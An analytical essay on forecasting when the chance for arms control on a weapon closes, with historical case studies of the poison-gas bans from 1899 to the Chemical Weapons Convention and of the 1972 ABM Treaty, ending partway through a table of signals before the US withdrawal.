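# Forecasting When the Window for Arms Control on a Military Technology Closes

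## What a closing window for arms control means

Arms control is any agreement or tacit understanding between states that limits how they develop, test, make, hold, transfer or use a weapon. States compete over most weapons without any such limit, and the chance to agree on one may not last, because a device that generals barely notice in one decade can become central to their war plans in the next. The window for arms control is the period in which states can still restrict a weapon. Forecasters therefore have to judge whether the window is open and how long it will stay open.

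Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, American strategists of the Cold War, defined arms control broadly, including "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that lower the risk, violence or expense of war. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, complain that analysts readily quote this definition but fail to apply it. A hotline between two capitals would count as arms control under this definition, even though it restricts no weapon. A narrower definition, limited to restrictions on weapons, is therefore better suited to asking when a window closes.

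States can limit a weapon at any stage of its life. They can keep others from getting the underlying technology, which is the aim of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They can ban testing, as the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did for nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They can ban production and stockpiling, as many states have done with land mines, or permit production and cap the numbers. They can restrict sales to other countries, or regulate only the weapon's use in war. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) set out most of this sequence in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* and add that a limit needs no treaty. It can rest on custom, a non-binding declaration or unwritten mutual restraint. These differences matter to forecasters because one kind of limit can become unattainable while another remains possible; for example, an army that will never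 scrap a missile may still agree not to export it.

### Three conditions for an open window

The window for arms control is open while at least one restriction meets three conditions. The states whose participation is necessary prefer it to no restriction. They can comply with it in practice, including during war if it governs wartime conduct. They can also monitor one another well enough to keep complying. The window closes when no restriction meets all three conditions and none is likely to in the foreseeable future.

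"Necessary states" are those that must consent for a restriction to achieve its purpose, and they vary with the restriction. A cap on two superpowers' missiles needs only those two to agree. Egel and Vaynman point out that the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on chemical and biological weapons, has made important progress without Russia. Russia's absence would weaken a ban on making those weapons far more.

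States can prefer a restriction even when relations between them are poor. During a tense period, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles. Each side has to believe that the other also gains from the deal, which is much easier to achieve than trust.

A hypothetical weapon shows how one condition for arms control can fail while the others still hold. Suppose engineers in two rival states design a small glider that drops from a balloon, lands in the grass beside an enemy runway and lies there for weeks until a radio signal sends it against the nearest aircraft. At first both governments would willingly give it up, since both have airfields to lose and most of the early models fail to activate. Then the weaker air force runs an exercise in which its gliders destroy half of the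 other side's bombers on the ground. Its generals come to see the glider as their only answer to those bombers, and they value it more than any ban the rival would sign. The window closes only because one side no longer wants a ban, since obeying one would still be easy and satellites would still catch a violator. Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important influence on whether states want a restriction.

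Suppose instead that no such exercise takes place, and the two governments agree to use gliders only against military airfields. War breaks out, and both air forces scatter their aircraft among civilian airports. A glider that landed ten days ago cannot distinguish a bomber from an airliner, and within a week commanders on both sides have broken a rule that both sides still want. Early in the twentieth century, states similarly kept limits on submarines and aerial bombing at first, then dropped them once war exposed the practical difficulties.

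The window can also close because verification fails first. The first gliders need a balloon thirty metres across and a test range that satellites can photograph. A later model hangs from an ordinary weather balloon and has the same airframe as a drone that farmers buy to survey crops. Both governments would still prefer a ban and could obey one, but neither can now tell whether the other is complying or has ten thousand gliders hidden in a barn, so each builds its own in case the other is cheating.

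### How states check on each other

Verification means finding out whether other parties are keeping an agreement. In *Verification* (1985), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Krass describes it as a series of steps in which a state gathers data, processes and analyses them, decides whether a violation occurred, and judges how much it matters for the state's security. The later steps depend heavily on professional and political judgement, and even the earlier ones seldom yield certainty. For instance, the SALT II treaty of 1979 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from changing a long-range missile's throw-weight, roughly the load it can carry, by more than 5 per cent. Krass thought that the techniques of the time might detect a change of that size with only about 50 per cent confidence. More sensitive monitoring does not fully solve this problem,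 because it also raises more false alarms.

States have two main ways of gathering the data. National technical means are the satellites, radars and other sensors a state uses to watch another from outside. In many treaties, the parties promise not to interfere with each other's sensors or deliberately hide things from them. On-site inspection sends people to another state's facilities or weapons. It can settle questions that satellites cannot, but inspectors who come to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn about other weapons there, or about how to attack the base. Egel and Vaynman put this risk at the centre of the problem. Two states that both want an agreement may find no arrangement that reveals enough to reassure one without exposing the other.

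Which method will do depends on the stage at which the limit falls. UNIDIR's *Verification of Disarmament or Limitation of Armaments* (1992), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, goes through the stages in turn:

- Research happens in laboratories that a state can hide fairly easily, and much of it serves civilian purposes too. Some experts regard limits on it as unverifiable for practical purposes.
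- Field tests are often the easiest part of development to watch from a distance, though a long-range ballistic missile gives itself away much more readily than a cruise missile.
- Production mostly happens indoors. It is also the one stage that no state can skip, and raw materials, power use and waste give clues.
- Deployed weapons come into the open for training. Outsiders can then spot a new type but struggle to count it, so a total ban is often easier to verify than a ceiling: a single sighting proves a violation.

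The stages that are hardest to monitor vary by weapon. An explosive nuclear test is relatively easy to detect, whereas a tank may be harder to monitor in testing than in production or in the field. A forecaster therefore needs to know each weapon's last observable stage, the last step in its development that outsiders can detect without inspection. For the imaginary glider, this was the tests with the big balloon. Once a state has passed that stage, its rivals must either obtain inspections or settle for a limit they can accept without verification. If the state refuses inspectors, the last observable stage is in effect the deadline for agreeing on a limit that rivals can verify.

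There is no fixed standard for "well enough" in the condition about checking. Meyer (1984), in *Verification and risk in arms control*, argues that the standard for an adequately verifiable treaty shifts with the political environment, and that governments should instead compare the danger of undetected cheating under an agreement with the danger of unconstrained arming without one. By that test, a ban can be worth signing even if some cheating would go undetected. SIPRI also gives no general answer to how much verification is enough, and leaves it to be negotiated for each agreement.

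This condition can also be met again after it has failed. In the 1970s, satellite surveillance let the superpowers verify some agreements without inspections. In the mid-1980s, the Soviet leadership decided it needed less secrecy, which helped to make intrusive inspection acceptable. Forecasting that a window has closed for good therefore also requires forecasting how sensors and governments' attitudes to secrecy will change.

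### Too early and too late

The Collingridge dilemma is a well-known argument that the right moment to restrict any technology is hard to find. The British historian of science David Collingridge made it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that while a technology is young, people can still change its course but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

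*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to alter the design and use of cars, but nobody could foresee smog or leaded petrol. Today everyone can see the damage, but cars are hard to change because whole economies depend on them. A later restatement, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, explains that people can't foresee a technology's effects early on because the effects become evident only as people build it into products and spread them through society. Collingridge called the later rigidity entrenchment. Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Competition, including competition between nation-states, adds to entrenchment because rivals race to perfect the same design and stop looking at alternatives.

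This argument applies to weapons with one amendment. A weapon's harmfulness is clear from the start, so the early uncertainty is largely about advantage: how well the weapon will work, who will have it first and how long that lead will last. Canfil's *Controlling Tomorrow*, which uses data on anticipatory agreements since 1850, argues that restricting a technology in advance appeals only to unusually prescient states with reason to suspect that their initial lead will be short. If that is right, many windows are narrow at the early end as well, because the leading state has to doubt its own lead before it will give anything up.

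Taken strictly, the dilemma leaves no window at all, because by the time anyone knows enough to control a technology, controlling it is impractical. Croy rejects this strict version because knowledge of a technology grows gradually, and many technologies go through a long middle period when some useful prediction is possible and change is still practical. Collingridge's own remedy was to favour decisions that are easy to correct, but Croy objects that estimating how hard a correction will be requires the kind of prediction Collingridge had declared impossible.

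There is some evidence against the late half of the dilemma too. UNIDIR cites a suggestion by the political scientist Joseph Kruzel that agreements tend to come either just after research ends, before heavy spending on production begins, or once the weapon is fully deployed. Ease of verification may be part of the reason. In remarks published by the Carnegie Endowment (2019), the arms control researcher Ulrich Kühn called it a false impression that policymakers are coming too late to regulate new technologies with both civilian and military uses. Kühn noted that states took more than forty years to arrive at the Missile Technology Control Regime. But that regime restrains exports, and the states that founded it kept their own missiles. The example shows that states could still agree to limit exports at a late stage, but not that they could still have agreed to a stricter limit that might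 have been possible earlier.

### Four outcomes, and why closing is invisible

People who say that the world "missed its chance" with a weapon may have any of four histories in mind. In the first, the window never opened, because no restriction ever met all three conditions at once. In the second, the window opened and states could have reached an agreement, but they delayed, bargained too hard, or did not realise what was on offer until it was gone. In the third, states reached an agreement and the restriction still holds. In the fourth, they reached an agreement that later collapsed because a party no longer wanted it, could no longer keep it, or could no longer check compliance.

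An agreement that eventually fails can still reduce harm while it holds, as Scharre and Lamberth argue. Its collapse therefore does not show that the agreement was a mistake or that the window was never open. Cheating also does not necessarily end an agreement. The Soviet Union violated SALT II by developing a forbidden missile and encrypting test data, but Egel and Vaynman observe that the agreement survived and that the United States and the Soviet Union later concluded others.

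The two cases hardest to tell apart are a window that never opened and one that states missed, because neither produces a treaty. To say that a window closed is to make a claim about agreements that states did not make, which nobody can observe. A treaty that the parties sign and keep proves that a window was open, but the absence of one proves very little, since the states may have been unwilling, or willing but too slow. Decades later, historians may learn from archives that a government would have accepted an offer nobody made. At the time, the evidence is mostly official positions, which governments adjust for bargaining.

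The chance that states will sign an agreement within five years is *p* × *q*, where *p* is the probability that the window is open now and *q* is the probability that they will sign in that time if it is. This assumes for simplicity that a window closed now stays closed for those five years. Suppose one analyst thinks the window is probably shut (*p* = 0.2) but that states would move fast if it were open (*q* = 0.5), while another thinks it is probably open (*p* = 0.8) but that diplomacy is slow (*q* = 0.125). Both forecast a 10 per cent chance of agreement, and five years without a treaty would not show which of them was right. But they would give a foreign ministry opposite advice, because a harder diplomatic push might well succeed if the second analyst is right.

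A forecaster has to work from signals instead, meaning things observable at the time that made closing more or less likely. The way to learn which signals deserve attention is to look at weapons whose histories are long enough to judge, and to keep what people knew on a given date apart from what they learned afterwards. Five such weapons, with the restriction at stake and the years to watch, are these:

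| Weapon | Restriction at stake | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | Ban on use | 1899, 1915, 1925 |
| Missile defence (systems meant to destroy incoming missiles) | Limit on deployment | 1972, 2002 |
| Multiple-warhead missiles (each warhead with its own target) | Limit on testing and deployment | 1969, 1970 |
| Blinding lasers | Ban on use and transfer | 1995 |
| Armed drones | Limits on export | From 1987 |

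## Poison gas: banned in 1899, used in 1915, banned again

In 1899, delegates from twenty-six countries met at The Hague at the invitation of Tsar Nicholas II of Russia, who wanted to slow the growth of armaments. Most agreed to ban shells that spread poison gas, a weapon no army yet had. The ban failed in April 1915, when Germany released chlorine at Ypres in Belgium, and soon both sides were using gas freely. In 1925, states adopted a wider ban, and the main enemies in Europe largely kept to it on the battlefields of the Second World War.

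### The ban of 1899 and Mahan's objections

The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* prohibited its parties from using "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". They remained free to study, make and stockpile such shells. The ban applied only in wars between parties, and it lapsed as soon as a state outside the declaration joined either side. Any party could withdraw on a year's notice.

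In *The Two Hague Conferences and Their Contributions to International Law*, Hull (1908) recounts an Austro-Hungarian delegate's complaint that all explosives give off more or less harmful gas. Captain Scheine of Russia replied that the ban would cover only shells meant to spread it. Supporters of the ban compared gas to poisoned drinking water and argued that, in a besieged city, it would kill more civilians than ordinary shells.

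The United States voted against the 1899 ban. Its naval delegate, Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, the most influential naval strategist of the time, gave three reasons in a report to his government. First, "no shell emitting such gases is as yet in practical use", and nobody had tested one properly, so delegates could not know whether gas would be decisive or whether it would injure men more than was necessary to disable them. If someone did produce a working gas shell, Mahan wrote, "then, and not before, men will be able to vote intelligently". Second, people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel and treacherous too, and armies and navies now used both without scruple. Third, it made no sense to forbid choking men with gas while allowing a navy to blow the bottom out of a ship at midnight and drown four or five hundred.

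John Hay, the secretary of state, had given the delegation similar instructions. He questioned the wisdom of restraining American inventors and thought it "doubtful if an international agreement of this nature would prove effective". Andrew White, who led the delegation, feared that armies would use gas against towns, but felt unable to overrule the naval experts. Britain also voted no because the vote was not unanimous, but it accepted the declaration in 1907, which by Hull's account left the United States alone in opposition.

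Mahan's second and third reasons could apply to a weapon at any stage, but his first is about timing. Nobody can judge a weapon before it is built, which is the early half of the Collingridge dilemma. He was partly right, because the delegates guessed wrong about how armies would deliver gas. They could have drafted a better ban if they had waited for a working weapon.

But the states that learned the facts Mahan wanted did so between 1915 and 1918, when they were at war and in no position to negotiate. Gas did not decide the war, and it injured far more men than it killed. *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, an essay on the disarmament blog The Trench, quotes official British figures of 180,983 soldiers gassed, of whom 6,062 died, though official statistics left out whole categories of victims. When states voted again in 1925, they knew what gas could do, and they again chose a ban.

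Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, argues that the 1899 gas ban was easy to agree on because nobody had the weapon or thought it very important. Yet the ban made any use of gas controversial, even against soldiers, whereas people objected to other weapons mainly when armies used them against civilians or the wounded. The ban came too early to be well drafted, but that is a less serious fault than the one Mahan found in it.

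### How the ban failed

French troops took tear-gas grenades to war in August 1914 and soon discarded them as useless. The German army went further, according to Heller's *Chemical Warfare in World War I*, a US Army study. On 27 October it fired 3,000 shells at British troops near Neuve-Chapelle, with an irritant replacing part of the explosive. The General Staff then asked chemists for something more effective that would get round the Hague declaration. They designed a shell that held both gas and a charge to scatter splinters, so that spreading gas was not its sole object. On 31 January 1915 the army fired 18,000 of these at Russian positions at Bolimov, where the cold kept the chemical from vaporising.

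The chemist Fritz Haber proposed releasing gas from cylinders instead of shells. On 22 April, German soldiers at Ypres opened 5,730 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it over two French divisions, which collapsed, leaving a gap in the line more than four miles wide. But the German command had treated the attack as an experiment and had no reserves ready to exploit the gap.

Within weeks the British Parliament discussed the wording of the ban. Hansard (1915), the parliamentary record, shows that on 18 May a member named Denman asked whether any convention forbade gas that did not come from a projectile. Harold Tennant, answering for the War Office, admitted that the declaration mentioned only projectiles, but said that its purpose was to stop armies from spreading gas, whatever means they used.

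For years, German lawyers argued that Germany's use of gas was legal. *Challenging the Laws of War by Technology, Blazing Nationalism and Militarism* (Vec, 2017) collects their defences, which were that the declaration did not apply, that France had broken it first, and that gas was not "poison" under the separate Hague rules on land warfare. Scharre and Lamberth object that Germany had fired gas-filled projectiles twice before Ypres, which undermines its claim to have respected the ban on them. This objection is weakened because the declaration banned only projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread gas, and those shells were also meant to wound with metal fragments, so Germany could claim to have obeyed the letter of the declaration at every step up to Ypres.

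Better drafting would probably not have saved the ban. The rules on land warfare already forbade poison, however it was delivered, but armies used gas anyway. According to Scharre and Lamberth, by the spring of 1915 all sides were desperate to break the deadlock, and none yet knew how little gas would achieve. Germany also feared that France would use it first.

The use of gas then spread through retaliation. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, a German army commander, had worried that the Allies would respond with gas of their own, with the prevailing westerly wind behind them. According to Heller, the Allies hesitated at first for fear of encouraging more gas warfare. The British cabinet agreed to use gas when its commander in the field reported that lacking it would seriously harm his troops' morale. British soldiers released chlorine at Loos that September, and some of it blew back into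 their own trenches.

Both sides were soon firing gas from artillery and mortars, and had stopped pretending to follow the Hague rules. By the end of the war they had developed 21 toxic agents and fired 66 million gas shells. The declaration was already restraining nobody by April 1917, when it lost its force under its own terms because the United States, which had never joined it, entered the war.

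### What a forecaster could have seen

There were few warning signs before 1914, and the most visible trend was reassuring, since Britain had joined the ban. But a manual published by the German General Staff in 1902 held that a state at war may use any means that serves its aim, and that custom might limit it but international law did not. Foreign lawyers quoted the manual critically at the time. France was openly testing tear gas, and in 1912 its police used gas grenades to catch a gang of bank robbers. Germany's highly advanced dye industry gave it the means to develop chemical weapons.

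It is less clear whether Germany was already working on gas weapons. Heller writes that Germany did not experiment with them for military use before the war, while Jones, in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*, says that Germany, France and Britain all did research. Historians still dispute this, so an outsider in 1913 could hardly have based a forecast on it.

The lawyers did not foresee gas warfare either. Vec finds that their commentaries on the ban on poison dealt with poisoned wells, food and the spread of disease, and hardly mentioned gas. One exception was the French jurist Frantz Despagnet, who in 1905 discussed the possibility of poisoning the air. Most people in 1914 expected a short war, and a careful forecaster might have expected the ban to survive one. To predict that the ban would fail, a forecaster would first have had to predict the deadlock in the trenches.

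The signs grew stronger after August 1914, but the armies misread them. At Neuve-Chapelle, the British never realised that they were under chemical attack, even though a ban on use should be the easiest kind to monitor, because the victims should know what was used against them. The Germans mistakenly suspected a chemical attack when several of their soldiers suffocated during a French bombardment. Allied newspapers were reporting that a new French explosive, turpinite, gave off deadly fumes, but a medical team concluded that carbon monoxide had killed the men in their dugout. Heller thinks such reports and experiences may still have spurred German work on gas.

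### The second ban

In February 1918 the International Committee of the Red Cross appealed to both sides to stop using gas. The Allies defended their own use as reprisal, and gas warfare continued. No restriction on gas met the conditions for an open window at that point, and anyone who believed that battlefield use closes a window permanently would have concluded that this one had closed.

Even after the war, many experts doubted that states could ban gas outright. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, where the victorious powers negotiated limits on their navies, a subcommittee also studied gas. It reported that states could not prohibit research, or restrict the manufacture of several of the gases, because their peacetime use was growing. It concluded that the only practicable limit was a ban on using gas against cities and other large groups of civilians, though its American members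 wanted no restriction on use at all.

The American delegation overruled its own experts. The Trench recounts that on the day of the report, the delegate Elihu Root proposed a complete ban on using poison gas, borrowing language from the Treaty of Versailles, which had forbidden Germany to make or import it. The conference adopted his proposal. The resulting treaty never took effect because France did not ratify it, but its wording was available when states next took up the question.

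That happened in Geneva in 1925, at a League of Nations conference on the arms trade originally meant to cover only conventional weapons. The United States raised the issue of gas, and the delegates ran into the problem that toxic chemicals also have peaceful uses, as The Trench explains. On 17 June they signed the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", of similar liquids, materials and devices, and of bacteriological weapons. The ban is not limited to projectiles or to weapons whose sole object is to spread gas, so the old excuses no longer worked.

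The protocol let states keep their gas stocks, and many joined with the reservation that it would no longer bind them towards any state that broke it. These reservations turned the protocol into a promise not to use gas first (Price, 1995, *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*).

The experts at Washington were right that states could not yet control production, but wrong that soldiers had to remain legitimate targets for gas. The war had helped make a ban on use attainable, because armies had learned from it that they would give up little by accepting one. Gas killed an estimated 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the war's dead, and had little effect on the outcome.

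Battlefield use is therefore weak evidence on its own that a window has closed for good. The lessons armies draw from using a weapon probably matter more. Gas disappointed most armies in the First World War. Submarines and aerial bombing were also used heavily in that war, but attempts to limit them went differently.

### Why armies held back in the Second World War

Between the world wars, many people expected the next war to be a gas war. In 1927 the British MP Ellen Wilkinson told the House of Commons that chemical bombs would leave cities "utterly uninhabitable". When war came, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. Germany murdered people with gas in the Holocaust, and Japan used chemical weapons against China, which had none. But armies hardly used gas on the battlefields of Europe, apart from a few incidents in Poland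 that may have been unauthorised or accidental.

Fear of reprisal is the most common explanation, and British records from 1944 provide good evidence for it. Schmidt (2017), in *Preparing for Poison Warfare*, describes how Winston Churchill asked the Chiefs of Staff that July to consider, in cold blood, whether to "drench Germany with poison gas". The Chiefs expected Germany to retaliate at once, with London as the main target. They also worried about Allied prisoners of war and about how the British public would react to gas attacks that its government could have avoided.

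Their reply also supports a second explanation, that gas had little military value. They thought gas might help Allied troops break through German defences in France, but could also slow the advance and damage relations with the local population. For Scharre and Lamberth, the main difference between the two wars was what governments knew about gas's military value. In 1915 gas was an unknown that might have ended the deadlock, but by 1939 governments knew it would not transform a battle and would bring retaliation.

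Price finds both explanations incomplete. He accepts that fear of retaliation largely restrained Hitler, but points to scores of other wars in which a state with chemical weapons did not use them against an enemy that had none. Military opinion was also less settled than the second explanation suggests. During the Pacific war an American general, Alden Waitt, called gas "the most promising of all weapons for overcoming cave defenses". Price argues that a taboo also held governments back. Legal bans and fear for civilians had made gas seem illegitimate, and each war fought without it made it harder to justify using gas in the next.

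Churchill's request is hard to reconcile with this view. He called it absurd to consider morality, since everyone had used gas in the previous war, and compared such scruples to changing fashions in skirt lengths. The Chiefs of Staff based their advice on military grounds. But the taboo may have had its effect earlier, when governments decided how much to spend on gas. Price's 1995 article cites evidence that Germany gave chemical weapons low priority partly because of legal restraints. Gas is less useful to an army that has neglected it, so the ban may have been partly responsible for the low military value of gas.

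These explanations imply different forecasts. If fear of reprisal restrains states, they should use gas mainly against enemies who cannot reply in kind, as Japan did. If the taboo restrains them, they should rarely use it even against those enemies. Fear of reprisal seems to better explain Britain's decision in 1944, but it doesn't explain why many one-sided wars were fought without gas. Whatever its cause, the restraint in Europe strengthened the later case for a ban. At US Senate hearings on Iraq's use of chemical weapons, someone remarked that even Hitler had not used them, though nobody present knew why.

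### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

The Geneva Protocol did not prevent every use. Egypt used chemical weapons in Yemen in the 1960s, and both sides used them in the Iran–Iraq War of the 1980s. Yet after each breach states jointly renewed their commitment, according to *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons*, and the ban gradually became customary law, binding even on states that had never signed.

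In 1993 states agreed to a kind of limit that the experts at Washington had thought impractical. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile chemical weapons and requires them to destroy any they have. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check weapons stores and watch the destruction. They also visit civilian chemical plants, which partly addresses the old problem that the same chemicals serve both industry and war. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a short-notice inspection.

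Scharre and Lamberth report that members had destroyed 99 per cent of their declared stocks by 2022. The United States destroyed the last of its declared weapons in July 2023, which completed the destruction of all stockpiles declared by then.

Inspectors can't supervise the destruction of weapons that a government hides. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack that August, and Bashar al-Assad's government later used chemical weapons again. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, against Ukrainian troops. Later that year the OPCW found riot-control gas in samples from the Ukrainian front but didn't say who had used it. The convention forbids using riot-control gas as a method of warfare. Russia denies using chemical weapons. No other government has responded to these attacks by openly adopting gas weapons,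 as Britain did within five months of Ypres.

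## Missile defence: a limit agreed in 1972 and abandoned in 2002

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to defend their whole territories against each other's nuclear missiles. The treaty lasted until the United States left it in June 2002. States had banned gas shells in 1899 before any army possessed them, but the ABM Treaty came after the United States had spent billions of dollars on research and the Soviet Union had put interceptors around Moscow. A forecaster who believed that limits have to come before deployment would not have expected the treaty.

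### Why a defence can bring more missiles

Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defence, argued in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967) that the United States could deter a nuclear attack as long as it could absorb one and still destroy the attacker. He estimated that 400 American weapons of about a megaton each would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. On this reasoning, deterrence depends on how many warheads reach their targets, so a state whose rival builds a missile defence will want more warheads.

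Suppose a country has 100 warheads and believes that 80 must arrive to deter its rival. The rival builds 100 interceptors, each of which gets one shot at a different warhead and hits half the time, so only 50 warheads would arrive. The first country could restore the 80 by adding 30 warheads, but it doesn't know the hit rate, and a cautious planner will assume that every interceptor works and add 80. If the interceptors do hit half the time, 130 of the 180 warheads will arrive in a war, compared with 100 if the rival had built no defence.

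The same interceptors look more threatening if the rival attacks first. If it destroys 70 of the original 100 warheads on the ground, it can fire three interceptors at each of the remaining 30, and only about four will get through. Edmund Muskie, a Democratic senator, argued in *Safeguard and National Priorities* (1969) that a defence which might fail against a full surprise attack could work much better against a weakened retaliation, and that Soviet planners were bound to notice this.

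McNamara had quantified the problem in late 1966, in a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. He compared two versions of Nike-X, the system the army was then developing, in an all-out war in 1976 that began with a Soviet strike. He assumed the Soviet Union would respond to the lighter version with 200 mobile missiles and to the heavier one with 650.

| US defence | Investment | US deaths, no Soviet response | US deaths after Soviet response |
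|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 million | – |
| Light, with extra cover for 25 cities | $9.9 billion | 15 million | 90 million |
| Heavy, with extra cover for 50 cities | $19.4 billion | 10 million | 75 million |

The economics were less one-sided than these figures suggest. If Soviet leaders thought that being able to kill 22 million Americans was enough to deter an attack, they could offset each dollar of American defence with 25 cents of missiles. If they wanted to be able to kill 66 million, they would have to spend about $1.67 for each American dollar. McNamara's case rested on his judgement that they would spend whatever it took.

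American planners were already doing what he expected Soviet planners to do. According to the memorandum, the United States had to plan for the possibility of a large Soviet defence around the major Soviet cities by the early 1970s, and it lists missiles with several independently aimed warheads (MIRVs) among the precautions. When the treaty was signed, the Soviet Union had 64 launchers, all around Moscow.

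### From Glassboro to the Senate vote

In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey, and pressed him to set a time and place for talks on missile defence, but Kosygin would not. According to the State Department's summary, *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, Kosygin blamed world tension on offensive weapons and wanted to settle Vietnam and the Middle East first. He was also shocked by a speech in which Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, had argued that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones. The National Security Archive (2021), a research institute in Washington, describes Kosygin as bemused by McNamara's lunchtime talk on why defences were destabilising.

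Kosygin objected to limiting only defences. He told McNamara that he would agree if the talks covered offensive arms as well, and Johnson replied that this was what he had in mind. The Soviet Union was still well behind in long-range missiles, so a limit on defences alone would have left the American lead intact.

The Soviet position changed within thirty months of Kosygin's answer, so a forecaster who took that answer as settled policy would have been wrong. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) recounts that once the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969, Soviet negotiators themselves argued for a treaty on missile defence. It describes American ABM technology as their greatest concern. The Soviet Union was also close to matching the United States in missile launchers, and hoped to turn that into diplomatic prestige. These explanations are plausible, but *The Purposes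 of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) warns that the evidence on Soviet motives is limited and mixed.

On 18 September 1967, twelve weeks after Glassboro, McNamara announced that the United States would build a missile defence after all. In the speech (U.S. Department of Defense, 1967), he warned that a heavy system would set off an "action-reaction phenomenon", then presented a light one, called Sentinel, to defend against China. A newspaper report, *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls*, gave the price as $5 billion. According to Time, some critics immediately attacked the system as far too little and others as much too much.

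In March 1969 Richard Nixon's new administration replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, a plan for a dozen sites that it presented mainly as protection for American missile silos. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and his deputy David Packard thought that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a system far better than anything the Soviet Union could build. Muskie doubted that Safeguard would work. Its computing was untested, an attacker could blind its unshielded radars, and the Soviet Union could offset the $6–7 billion system with a few months' missile production. He said that if the Senate authorised deployment, "we may well be stepping across that point of no return".

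That August the Senate split 50–50, and Vice President Spiro Agnew's vote saved Safeguard. Muskie's forecast was wrong, at least on missile defence, partly because the vote was so close. Maurer shows that the opposition in Congress convinced Laird and Packard that they would not get their twelve sites soon, so they began to favour a strict treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to whatever Congress would fund. They now agreed with the State Department and the arms control agency, which wanted a strict limit because they thought missile defence was dangerous. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites each, and Soviet negotiators immediately accepted the principle.

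The Pentagon soon regretted the offer. In 1971, when Congress looked readier to pay for defences around missile fields, the Pentagon demanded four American sites for each Soviet one, and later two for one. Soviet negotiators insisted on equality, and Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, concluded that the Soviets would accept nothing else. Nixon himself had little interest in SALT, telling Kissinger less than three weeks before the signing, "I couldn't care less about it" (Kieninger, 2016, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*).

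### What the treaty allowed

Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) in Moscow on 26 May. Its main terms were these:

- Neither party could deploy a defence of its whole territory or prepare the base for one.
- Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. Each site could have a radius of 150 kilometres and no more than 100 interceptors on 100 launchers.
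- Both had to keep within limits on the radars at each site. They could build new early-warning radars only on the edge of their territory, facing outwards, where they would be less useful for guiding interceptors.
- Neither could develop, test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.
- Each would check the other by national technical means, without interference or deliberate concealment. A joint commission would deal with disputes.

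The treaty had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. In July 1974 the two governments signed a *Protocol to the Treaty* that cut each side's allowance to one site. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow. The United States kept the one defending its missile fields near Grand Forks, North Dakota, but shut it down in 1976, months after completing it.

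### Why agreement was possible so late

Nobody knew whether the systems would work, so neither government had to give up a proven weapon. In a 1966 memorandum, McNamara warned that decoys might fool the radars, and that nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, including those of the defender's own interceptors, could blind the radars. Programmers would also have to foresee every kind of attack. An earlier system, Nike-Zeus, would have cost $13–14 billion, and the army would have had to remove most of it almost before it was ready. McNamara expected a full defence against the Soviet Union to end up costing about $40 billion over ten years.

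Missile defences were also hard to hide. They needed enormous radars that took years to build, and by 1966 American intelligence could describe the complexes around Moscow, down to the 16 launchers at each. Even if Johnson had ordered Nike-X in January 1967, the first part would not have been working until fiscal 1971. A violator would therefore have given its rival years of warning. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, far inland where the treaty forbade it, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation. Deployment itself was the last observable stage for missile defence, so a limit that both sides could check was still possible after deployment began.

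American analysts could not agree whether a second Soviet system, which they called Tallinn, was meant to shoot down bombers, missiles or both. The treaty dealt with this ambiguity by barring both parties from giving non-ABM missiles and radars an ABM capability or testing them in that role. Some American officials wanted to ban missile defence altogether, since a ban that covered testing would have been easier to verify. The Pentagon accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating so that it could keep testing.

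Only two states had to agree, because no other country was close to having its own missile defence. These conditions made a treaty possible, but Cameron's account suggests that its timing also depended on Nixon's need for a success. By late 1970 he had made little progress on Vietnam or China, so the White House sped up the talks.

### Eighteen years of warnings

The United States gave notice on 13 December 2001 that it would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Observers had already seen many signs that it might, some much more useful for forecasting than others.

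| Date | Signal | Time before notice |
|---|---|---|
| March 1983 | Ronald Reagan announces what becomes the Strategic Defense Initiative | 18 years 9 months |
| October 1985 | Reagan's officials claim that the treaty allows tests of new kinds of defence | 16 years 2 months |
| October 1993 | A treaty review leads to talks on which defences it covers | 8 years 2 months |
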